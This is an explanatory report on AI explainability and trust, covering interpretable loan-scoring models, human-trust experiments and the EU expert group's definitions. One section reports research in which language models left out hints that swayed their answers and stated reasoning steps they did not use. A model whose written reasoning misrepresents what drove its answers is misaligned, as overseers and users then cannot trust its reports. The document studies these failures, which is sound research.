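Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, she argues, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. When a model is simple enough to understand directly, its actual calculation is the explanation, so the explanation is faithful.

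Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate when the data come as a table of meaningful facts, such as a typical loan application. On records from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule model had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

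Rudin's evidence includes a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, understandable models predicted just as well on FICO's data, and one of them won a prize.

She also argues that this is to be expected because a limited set of data usually leaves room for many different models that are about equally accurate. The larger this group is, the more likely it is to include one that people can understand. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for any particular bank, or that the bank's analysts could find it.

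An understandable model doesn't have to be small, either. A bank's model could have hundreds of grounds for refusal, each a short combination of conditions, such as a recent missed payment and a high share of overdue accounts. An applicant who met one of these grounds would need to hear only that one, and it would be a real reason for the refusal whatever else was in her file.

Defenders of complex models can reply that small differences in accuracy add up. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. For a bank making 100,000 lending decisions, a difference of one percentage point would affect 1,000 people. Rudin answers that understanding the results let her team find errors in the data, and that correcting them improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm would have.

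The reply is stronger when the data aren't tables of facts. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where the data are raw pixels. She points to image networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photo with parts of training images, and are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. But these networks are only partly understandable, because a person can see that the network matched this bird's throat to a sparrow's throat, but not why it rated them as similar. And no list of rules can hold a conversation, so her proposal offers no replacement for today's language models.

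For ordinary loan scoring, though, her case looks strong. She suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate understandable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the understandable alternatives are. A supervisor could then at least see how much accuracy the bank gains by using a model it can't explain.

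### Can language models explain themselves?

Language models often write out their reasoning step by step before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text looks like an explanation of the answer. If a bank's model writes that an applicant's income is steady but her debts are too high, a loan officer will naturally assume that the debts caused the refusal. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) states this assumption more exactly: the steps the model depends on are the ones its text presents as support.

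The most common test of whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer uses hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion that the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions that influence. Young recounts the early results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that hints swayed models' answers without being mentioned in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

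Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Individual models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers, and the share depended more on model family and training method than on size. The models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their working but only about 28.6% of the time in their final answers. A bank that showed applicants only the final answer would leave out the more informative part.

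*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) reports a replication on thirty models, done with an automated research system from Redwood Research. All of the models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points when questions that the models sometimes answered correctly without help were removed, but it remained for every model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them.

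These percentages are less reliable than they look. The replication used one AI model to judge the reasoning of others, and an older judge model rated the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts as much less faithful than a newer one did. Newer closed models also show users only a summary of their reasoning, so the test may be measuring the summary instead of the reasoning itself. This lack of transparency makes the models' explanations harder to check.

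Hint tests also reveal little about which parts of the reasoning mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting small Qwen3 models 50 times from each step of their solutions to maths problems and counting how often they reached the same final answer. In one solution, the chance of reaching that answer did not change after a suggestion to check the problem setup, but rose from about 52% to about 94% after a later, similarly worded suggestion to check the coordinates of a point. AI judges given only the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was achievable. Training a judge for the task helped a lot on solutions with wrong final answers and much less on those with right ones.

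*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports a more direct test. The experimenters replaced a model's internal activity at one stated step with its activity from a version of the problem in which that step had a different result. If the final answer changed to match, the model had used the step. The more capable of the two models did better on this test, while the weaker one increasingly stated steps it didn't use as the tasks got harder.

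Another approach tests whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in other cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from every model tested improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. So the explanations are informative, but even those from the best models corrected only about a third of the predictions that had been wrong.

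Models do worse at giving counterfactuals about themselves. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that they tend to name a change that is far larger than necessary or too small to alter the answer. For the applicant with an income of 40,000, "you would need 200,000" is true but useless. "You would need 45,000" is worse, because she could get the raise, apply again and still be rejected with a score of −0.35. The correct figure, calculated from the bank's formula, is 52,000.

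*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same input, so running it once may not be enough to judge its explanation. A model also doesn't seem to have special insight into itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, then trained each on the same evidence about the other. The models predicted each other as well as themselves. A loan officer should therefore treat a model's account of its own decision as a hypothesis, and test it by changing the application.

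### What interpretability research can explain

Interpretability researchers try, with some success, to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it, without relying on what it writes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that answered an English prompt in Russian. Researchers used an interpretability tool to trace this to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Research with the same tool showed that a model writing a rhyming couplet internally represented a candidate for the final rhyme by the end of the first line. Such tools have also helped uncover odd behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

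They did less well on behaviour that arose naturally. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked it whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. Giving the system any of three tools for reading the model's internal activity did not improve its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool, which describes internal activity in ordinary language, stated the connection in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. Karvonen and colleagues also found that an AI model could guess the causes in the published success stories, including the Russian reply, from a description of the behaviour alone.

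## Do transparency and explanations lead people to trust AI when they should?

Explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI system's advice, but two large research projects found little evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Disclosing the use of AI tends to lower trust, at least in the person who used it. Whether these effects are good depends on whether the AI or the person deserved the trust, and most experiments don't measure that.

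### Attitudes and behaviour

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system or by watching whether they follow its advice. The two methods can give different answers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 1,250 people to estimate New York apartment prices, most of them with help from a statistical model. People who could see the workings of a two-variable model rated their confidence in it 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people who saw only the outputs of an eight-variable model. But on average, the two groups' own estimates were equally far from their model's. The difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 other people.

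Behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) let people spend tokens to see the source of a news article, assuming that people check what they distrust. In interviews, 22 of the 34 readers said they had spent a token because the topic interested them, 19 mentioned trust, and eight had spent one because it was the last article. Similarly, a loan officer who opens an applicant's file after seeing the score may doubt the score or may just be curious.

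Wood objects to rating the trustworthiness of systems on a single scale. A weapon-targeting system may strike less reliably because its designers made it hold back when civilians are near, so it would rate lower on reliability and higher on ethics. The same might be true of a scoring model that passes unclear cases to a person.

### Trust that depends on the system

People's attitudes and behaviour don't show whether their trust is deserved. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) offer a definition that would. They argue that trust in AI always concerns some contract, meaning behaviour that people expect of the system, whether written down or not. One contract for the bank's model might be to predict defaults accurately, and another not to discriminate. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep it. People trust the model for that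 contract if they think it can keep it and accept the risk that it can't.

The idea comes partly from Hawley's account of trust as reliance on a commitment. A model can't make a commitment, but Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation.

Trust is *warranted*, on their account, if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a loan officer trusts a scoring model because the software looks expensive. The officer would trust the model just as much if it got worse, so the trust is unwarranted. If the officer instead trusts it because few of the loans it recommended have gone bad, the trust is warranted, because the officer would eventually stop trusting a worse model. The officer who was impressed by the software may happen to have an excellent model, and then nothing goes wrong, but the trust is still unwarranted. *A Systematic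 Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly says that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

This suggests an experiment, which Jacovi and colleagues describe in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Make the model better or worse.
3. Measure their trust again.

They say that the size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. This seems right about the cause of trust, but it counts overreaction as a sign of warranted trust. An officer who stops relying on a model because its accuracy fell from 90% to 88% would show a large change, but would then trust the model far too little. A good experiment would also check whether the new level of trust suits the changed model.

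Jacovi and colleagues identify two sources of warranted trust. One is the system's record on test cases that resemble the ones it will face. The other is its reasoning, if people understand it and it matches their own idea of good reasoning. The need for this match limits how much explanations can help most loan applicants. Someone who doesn't know how a lender should judge risk could follow every branch of a small decision tree without gaining a reason to trust it.

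### A hundred loan recommendations

Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loans, and 80 of its recommendations are correct. A loan officer who rejects a recommendation does the opposite. The table shows three officers who might all give the model four out of five on a questionnaire.

| Officer | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
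|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Accepts the correct 80 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Researchers call trust *calibrated* when it matches how trustworthy the system is. The second officer makes more mistakes than the one who accepts everything, yet looks perfectly calibrated because the model is correct 80% of the time and the officer accepts 80% of its advice. A study that recorded only how often people followed the advice couldn't distinguish the second officer from the third.

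The officer needs to know which recommendations to accept. Jacovi and colleagues make this point with a model that is no better than chance overall. Such a model might be correct for 45 of 50 salaried applicants and 5 of 50 self-employed ones, giving it an accuracy of 50%. If an explanation reveals this pattern, the officer can follow the model for salaried applicants, do the opposite for self-employed ones, and get 90 decisions right. However, real models' errors rarely follow such a clear pattern.

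In practice a bank can't fill in the whole table, because it finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. So an officer can learn from experience that the model approves too many bad loans, but not that it turns away good customers. Wrong approvals also cost the bank more than wrong refusals. With the earlier figures of 100 gained on a repaid loan and 900 lost on a default, catching one wrong approval is worth as much as catching nine wrong refusals.

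*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sets the goal of avoiding both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust. The second officer in the table shows both, accepting 16 bad recommendations and rejecting 16 good ones.

### Explanations and higher ratings

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports an experiment close to the bank's situation. People played a loan-approval game with advice from two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Mean trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 among people who got no explanation, 3.51 among those who saw which factors mattered, 3.87 among those who got more detailed explanations and 4.22 among those who could query the system.

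The study had 15 participants. If they were split evenly among the four kinds of explanation, each group had three or four people, so one person's high ratings could raise a group's average a lot. Even with 1,500 participants, the ratings couldn't have shown that explanations led people to trust the AI when they should. On one questionnaire item, participants said whether they could count on the tool "to be correct all the time". Neither model was always correct, so a higher score on that item meant a worse judgment.

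The design came close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, because every participant used both a good model and a bad one. Sunny could therefore have reported how far trust fell between the two under each kind of explanation, but gives only one average for both models and remarks that experts' trust was calibrated. People were also more accepting of the bad model when they could understand or challenge it. Sunny interprets this as a sign that people value a fair process, but it could equally mean that explanations made a bad model look better than it was.

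### Explanations and better decisions

Researchers had often found that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in all eight of the studies it lists, the AI would have done better still on its own. In one study of loan defaults, people working with the AI closed about 68% of the gap between the human score and the AI's. When an AI is much better than the people it advises, any explanation that makes them more likely to follow its advice will improve their results, even an uninformative one.

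Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as people. They had 1,626 crowd workers judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer law school admission test questions. Some workers saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words from the review. Workers were paid for each correct answer, so they could earn money by copying the AI. But the AI was 84% accurate on the reviews, and workers earned an extra bonus if their own accuracy was above 90%, so they had a reason to look for its mistakes.

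People working alone were 82% accurate on the beer reviews. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which beat both people and AI alone, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. On both the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved decisions when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task without help.

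Better explanations didn't fix the problem. For the reviews, one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, but accuracy was about the same as with automatic highlights. Still, on the beer reviews, 70% of workers who saw the hand-picked explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A bank that relied on a survey of its loan officers would conclude that the explanations were working, even if decisions were no more accurate.

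The researchers also tried having the system argue for the second most likely answer whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with it less when it was unsure, as intended, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. People who doubt the system still have to find the right answer, just as a loan officer who has learned to doubt a score still has to work out whether the applicant will repay.

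### When people can see how the model works

If explanations mislead because they leave things out, showing people the whole model might be safer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Their model was a linear regression that added $350,000 to an apartment's price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some versions used six more variables. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some people also saw the numbers the model used, while others saw it as a black box.

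People who saw the workings of the simple model were better at guessing what it would predict. They didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, though doing so would have improved their estimates. Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high because of the bathrooms. People who could see why the price was so high corrected it less than people who couldn't. In the first experiment, people who had no model made better estimates for a similar apartment with two bathrooms than people who had a model.

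The researchers think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, and two results support this. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who could then see its workings did no worse than the others. In the fourth, people who could see the workings did worse again, unless a message pointed out the odd combination of rooms. A bank could use both remedies by having officers judge a file before they see the score and by flagging unusual applications.

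Participants received a flat fee, so they lost no money if they made a bad estimate. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires some perceived risk, so the experiments may have measured attention more than trust. They can still be relevant to lending, where officers may also be paid the same whether or not they notice a strange application.

A bigger worry is that some of the systems studied are out of date. The language model that Bansal and colleagues used had trouble with some beer reviews that most people found easy, and current models are far more capable, so the accuracy figures no longer apply. Blind acceptance is less harmful when a system is seldom wrong, but people also get less practice at catching errors, and the system's explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. Linear regression, however, has not changed since 2018, and it is closely related to the logistic regressions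 that banks use for lending.

### Explanations after bad news

Applicants mostly want an explanation when the bank turns them down. The closest experiment to this is about grades. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people on an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to account for harsh and lenient graders. One group saw only their final grade, a second also read how the adjustment worked, and a third also saw the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them.

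Among people who got a lower grade than they expected, average trust on a scale from 0 to 6 was 3.02 with the least information, 3.72 with the explanation and 2.77 with all the information. Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide some transparency but not too much. However, the groups were small, and transparency had no significant effect on trust overall. Among people whose grades met their expectations, trust fell from 4.18 without the explanation to 3.70 with it. The explanation seems to have narrowed the gap in trust between the two groups partly by making this second group less trusting, though that drop could be due to chance.

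The trust score also averaged four questions, one of which asked how well people understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the score without making anyone more trusting. The results don't show whether the people who lost trust after seeing the original grades were confused or had noticed a real problem.

### Admitting to the use of AI

The simplest kind of transparency is to tell people that AI was involved. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, examined how this affects trust in the person who discloses it. Ober (2025), writing for their university in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Adding that a human had reviewed the output didn't help.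 Trust fell even further, though, when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

In a follow-up study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Average trust in the director was 2.38 among people who learned he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and 2.81 among people who heard nothing about AI. The researchers attribute the gap to AI use still seeming unusual, which makes the person using it seem less committed to the job and less sincere. If so, the gap should shrink as AI becomes ordinary at work. A dismissal letter is also an extreme case, since many people who don't mind AI in general might think someone losing their job deserves a letter written by a human.

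These experiments measure trust in a person, not in AI. They also compare an admission with silence, and people who hear nothing probably trust the director more because they assume that he wrote his own letter. The drop in trust after an admission could therefore be an overreaction or a reasonable correction. Researchers would have to vary the quality of the work as well to find out which. Schilke and Reimann point out that the penalty falls on people who follow disclosure rules and gives everyone else a reason to hide what they do. A loan officer who used a chatbot to write a refusal letter would be tempted to keep quiet, although getting caught would be worse than admitting it.

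Detailed notices about AI use may lower trust more than brief ones. All the news articles in Prajod and colleagues' experiment had been processed with ChatGPT, but readers saw the first four with no notice about AI. Later articles had either a one-line notice or a paragraph that described what the AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. The one-line notice made little difference to trust. The longer notice lowered average trust in lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15, but did not lower trust in political ones. Readers said they would subscribe after 50% of sessions without notices, 44% with short ones and 28% with long ones. The drop from 44% to 28% was statistically significant only when the notice said that AI had written most of the article.

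Even so, 22 of the 34 readers preferred the longer notice. Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organisations could favour short ones, which makes sense if the aim is to keep readers' trust. But the short notices told readers very little about how the outlet had produced the articles, and a publisher could use the same finding to justify never saying more. (Another six people took part but didn't notice or read the notice in at least one session, so the researchers left them out.)

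### O'Neill's objection

The philosopher Onora O'Neill criticised the idea that openness produces trust well before these experiments. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she observed that public institutions had become more open while trust in them seemed to have declined. Disclosure gives people information but not the means to judge it, and too much information can leave them more confused. She thought that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Openness can even encourage deception, because people who know that the public will read their words have a reason to write less honestly. For example, a loan officer might give franker reasons for a refusal in a private file than in a letter to the applicant.

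O'Neill has also argued that we should aim for people to trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who aren't, not for more trust, and that people need evidence they can assess and a chance to ask questions to do this.

The apartment experiments fit the first part of O'Neill's argument well, since people who got more information made worse use of it. The second part is harder to confirm. O'Neill recommends giving people the chance to ask questions, and the people in the loan game who could query the system had something like that chance. They reported the most trust, but nobody showed that their trust was well placed.

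Defenders of disclosure can reply that it works even if hardly anyone reads what a bank publishes. A bank that has to publish its error rates for different groups may fix the worst ones beforehand. Disclosure would then make the bank more trustworthy, even if nobody trusted it more as a result. O'Neill's point about massaged words suggests that the bank might change its figures instead of its conduct, so the reply is stronger when someone outside the bank can verify the figures.

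### Does checking replace trust?

A stronger claim is that transparency makes trust unnecessary, because people who can check something themselves don't have to take anyone's word for it. O'Neill agrees that trust is redundant where we have proof, and under Ferrario and colleagues' definition, a physician begins to trust a system only when they stop checking it. If this is right, a perfectly transparent bank would not be a trusted one, because nobody would need to trust it.

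This is true of any single fact that someone has checked completely. But an officer who redoes a regression on paper confirms only the arithmetic. The officer still trusts whoever chose the variables, whoever recorded the past loans and the applicant who stated an income. The officer can check each of these too, usually by relying on another person or document. O'Neill similarly argues that guarantees are useless unless they lead back to a source people trust.

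Most checking is also partial. Suppose an officer carefully checks 10 of the model's 100 recommendations, chosen at random. If 20 of the 100 are wrong, the chance that all 10 are correct is only about 10%, so the officer will probably discover that the model makes mistakes. If all 10 are correct, the officer has a decent reason to think that fewer than 20 are wrong, but still has to take the other 90 on trust. The checks have made that trust warranted, because a worse model would probably have failed them. This assumes that the officer can recognise a wrong recommendation, which people in the experiments often couldn't.

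### Experts who check for everyone else

Applicants can't examine even 10 recommendations, so some writers would leave the checking to a few experts. Jacovi and colleagues say an expert's opinion can give other people warranted trust in a system. The expert can assess the system without trusting it, just as a teacher can mark an exam without depending on the student. But the applicants have to trust the expert, which is a form of trust between people.

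The apartment experiments offer some evidence for this approach, though they weren't designed to test it. To find cases where the model would fail, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked at its numbers, saw that it gave bathrooms far too much weight, and picked apartments with too many of them. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the model's workings helped the researchers find the flaw but made ordinary users less likely to correct it. That is a good reason to show a model's workings to examiners and to give loan officers a warning about unusual cases instead.

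Even experts can trust models without good reason, as data scientists did in an experiment that Jacovi and colleagues cite. Experts may also never get to examine a model. Many UK financial firms, for example, rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

Applied to the applicants, Jacovi and colleagues' test is whether they would trust the bank's model less if it got worse. They would only if the experts were still checking the model, noticed the change and said so publicly, and the applicants heard about it. A certificate from three years ago meets none of these conditions, however thorough the original examination was.

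Expert approval also covers only what the experts tested. An auditor who checks whether a model predicts defaults has tested one contract, probably the one that matters most to the bank. The model could pass that test and still discriminate against self-employed or rural applicants, so an applicant who hears that experts approved it would need to ask what they tested.

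## How did the EU's expert group settle its definitions, and what did consultation change?

The 52 members of the AI HLEG, the European Commission's expert group, negotiated its definitions among themselves. They had nine months and borrowed much of their vocabulary. According to the group's coordinator, the public consultation on their draft changed how they wrote about trust and about the law. After the consultation they also rewrote their account of transparency and explainability, partly as respondents had suggested, but the coordinator doesn't say whether the respondents persuaded them.

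### Fifty-two members and nine months

The Commission set up the group in June 2018 and asked it for two documents, a set of ethics guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes how the members worked. Smuha coordinated the group, so she knows the process well and has some reason to defend it.

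Counts of the group's members by sector differ. Slides by Metzinger (2019), who was a member, list 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and add that only four members were philosophers. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that works on automated decision-making, counted 24 business representatives, 17 academics, 5 members from civil society and 6 others, such as the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. It published this count in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, with a response to the consultation written mainly by Loi.

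Business was the largest bloc on both counts but not a majority, with 44% of the seats in Metzinger's and 46% in AlgorithmWatch's. The counts differ more over civil society, which had 19% in Metzinger's and 10% in AlgorithmWatch's, probably because Metzinger included some members whom AlgorithmWatch classed as "others".

The group's rules called for consensus rather than a majority, and allowed a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could also refuse to sign and write a dissent. Smuha argues that no stakeholder group could therefore impose its views on the rest. That seems right, but a consensus rule makes it easier to block a sentence than to keep one in. Metzinger complained that the text no longer had any non-negotiable "Red Lines", meaning uses of AI it would rule out entirely. Smuha says that on the most disputed points, members often didn't divide along the lines of business, academia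 and civil society.

All the members signed, including Metzinger. In the article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted, he called the result a compromise he wasn't proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject.

Before there was a draft, members of the public sent in ideas through the European AI Alliance, an online forum. The headings included "Trusted AI" and "Transparency and Accountability", and every member of the expert group received the ideas before a workshop on 20 September 2018. The group published its draft on 18 December. The consultation ran for six weeks and closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 responses.

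According to the timetable in Metzinger's slides, the group planned to discuss a revised draft on 14 February and to reach agreement in principle on its first two chapters, which contained all the principles and requirements. That left 13 days to process the comments, at about 40 a day. The members finished the text at their ninth meeting, on 18 and 19 March. The final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), came out on 8 April. Smuha reports heavy criticism of the deadline, including from members of the group.

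### Where "explicability" came from

At their first meeting, the members heard about a statement on AI by another of the Commission's advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, but they relied mainly on the AI4People project for the principles in their draft. In 2018 Luciano Floridi and colleagues in that project had sorted the European Group's nine principles and 36 others under four headings from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice. They added a fifth for AI, which they called explicability.

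The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) explains in a footnote why the group used "explicability" instead of the more common "explainability". AI4People had introduced "explicability" to cover both intelligibility and explainability, and so to capture the need for both transparency and accountability. For example, a bank that gave applicants clear reasons for a refusal but held nobody accountable for wrong refusals would satisfy only part of the principle of explicability.

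The group's first attempt to explain explicability was muddled. It summarised the principle as "Operate transparently" and divided transparency into two kinds: technological transparency, which meant that people with different levels of expertise could audit and understand a system, and business model transparency, which meant that people knew what the system's developers and users intended. The group then called explicability a precondition for informed consent and, in the same sentence, recommended seeking informed consent to achieve explicability. Taken literally, this is circular, because a loan applicant would have to understand the scoring model before agreeing to it but would also have to agree before they could understand it.

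The final text drops beneficence, leaving four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Smuha lists beneficence among the points that members disputed most, but doesn't say why the group dropped it. Explicability now means that processes are transparent, that organisations openly communicate their systems' capabilities and purpose, and that decisions are explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. The group adds that people can't properly contest a decision without such information.

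The group tied explicability to consent in the draft, but to contesting decisions in the final text. The final version suits a loan applicant much better, because someone who needs a mortgage can hardly refuse to be scored but can still point out that the bank has the wrong income on file.

### How the definition of transparency changed

The group also merged its ten requirements for trustworthy AI into seven. Transparency was on both lists, but its contents changed a lot.

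| Term | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "the reduction of information asymmetry" | Traceability, explainability and communication |
| Explainability | A form of transparency: being able to describe, inspect and reproduce how a system decides and learns, and where its data come from | Being able to explain a system's technical processes and the human decisions around it |
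| Traceability | A technical method for achieving trustworthy AI | A part of transparency |
| Trust | Not in the glossary | Beliefs about another party, willingness to depend on that party, or both |
| Trustworthy AI | AI with an "ethical purpose", which includes obeying the law, and technical robustness | AI that is lawful, ethical and robust |

In economics, information asymmetry means that one side knows more than the other. The draft doesn't specify which side should learn more. In lending, the phrase usually refers to applicants knowing more about their own prospects than the bank does. A bank could reduce that asymmetry by demanding three more years of bank statements, but nobody would call this transparency. The group presumably meant that organisations know things the public doesn't. It dropped the phrase from the final definition.

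The draft's definition of explainability suited auditors, who might well want to reproduce a decision. It suited applicants less well, although elsewhere in the draft the group wanted laypeople to understand "the causality" of any algorithmic decision process that significantly affects their lives.

The final version is easier to apply to the bank. For traceability, the bank would document its data, how it gathered and labelled them, its algorithms and the resulting decisions. For explainability, it would give people explanations suited to their expertise, including how far the model shapes the bank's decisions. The score at which managers choose to refuse people would fall under explainability, whereas NIST would put it under transparency. For communication, the bank would tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and what the system can and can't do.

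The group also changed its requirements for black-box systems. In the draft, it wrote that a system can be trustworthy only if people can understand why it behaved as it did, but two sentences later it conceded that this was still an open challenge for neural networks. By that standard, no neural network of the time could have been trustworthy, except perhaps a very simple one.

In the final text, the group accepts that an explanation isn't always possible. Other measures may then be required, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. How much explicability people need depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be.

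This is more honest than a requirement that many companies could only have pretended to meet, but it may not help someone the bank has refused a loan, because good records and a clean audit wouldn't tell her why. The group itself had noted in the draft that traceability can show how a decision came about, but not always why. In his slides, Metzinger lists explicability among the unsolved problems and complains that the guidelines gloss over it with words like "traceability" and "auditability", which is a fair criticism in the applicant's case.

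The fallback also starts too late, because it applies once an organisation has a system it can't explain. Rudin would first ask whether the bank needed such a system, since understandable models often do as well on financial data in tables. The group instead says that organisations may have to trade explainability against accuracy.

### A definition of trust

In the draft, the group called trustworthy AI its "north star" and wrote that people would fully benefit from AI only if they could trust it. The glossary, which the group warned was incomplete, had entries for AI, bias, ethical purpose, human-centric AI and trustworthy AI, but not for trust. The draft came closest to defining trust when it listed what trust in AI includes, which was trust in the technology, in the rules that govern it, and in the way businesses and public bodies run AI services.

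The final glossary uses a definition of trust that Keng Siau and Weiyu Wang published in 2018. On this definition, trust can be a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both. Mayer and colleagues included the first three qualities in their model but distinguished predictability from trust.

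Because the definition offers alternatives, two people could use it and disagree about who trusts whom. An applicant who badly needs money may be willing to depend on a lender she thinks is greedy. She trusts the lender if trust means willingness to depend on someone, but not if it means believing they are benevolent. A loan officer who admires a model but won't act on its scores trusts it only if trust is a belief.

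The group's definition of trust also fits poorly with the rest of the document. The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. A bank's model could be all three without giving anyone grounds to believe it is benevolent, since it doesn't want anything. The group never fully explains why meeting its requirements should justify the beliefs that can make up trust under its definition.

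"Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" acknowledges that people don't usually ascribe trust to machines, but says they should be able to trust that AI systems are lawful, ethical and robust, and to trust everyone and every process involved in a system's life cycle.

The best-documented effect of the consultation on any of these definitions is a related addition to the main text. In a footnote, Smuha reports an objection from the feedback that trust belongs only between people, which is the core of the category-mistake argument. In response, she says, the group added a paragraph explaining that "trustworthy AI" refers to the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use the technology as well as the technology itself. The group wrote there that it is "the system in its overall context that may or may not engender trust".

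This brings the group closer to the philosophers who say we should trust the people behind AI. But the new paragraph still includes the trustworthiness of the AI system itself in what matters, so it only partly meets the objection that machines can't be trustworthy. Metzinger made his remark about "conceptual nonsense" after this change.

A year later, he sounded a little more relaxed. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, still saw fundamental problems with calling a technology trustworthy, but they praised the Commission for holding on to the ideal.

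The wider definition is also much more demanding, because the group wants it to include the trustworthiness of all the actors and processes around a system. For the bank's model, that means the bank, its supplier, and whoever collected the repayment records. One dishonest data broker would seem to make the whole arrangement untrustworthy, and the bank might never find out.

### AlgorithmWatch's questions

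In a response that AlgorithmWatch published, Loi and co-authors asked what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and why a code for trustworthy AI would be better than an ordinary code of ethics. They also asked whether the AI, the people behind it or a combination of the two is supposed to be trustworthy, and whether the same advice could suit both the computer scientist who maintains a system and the people who use it.

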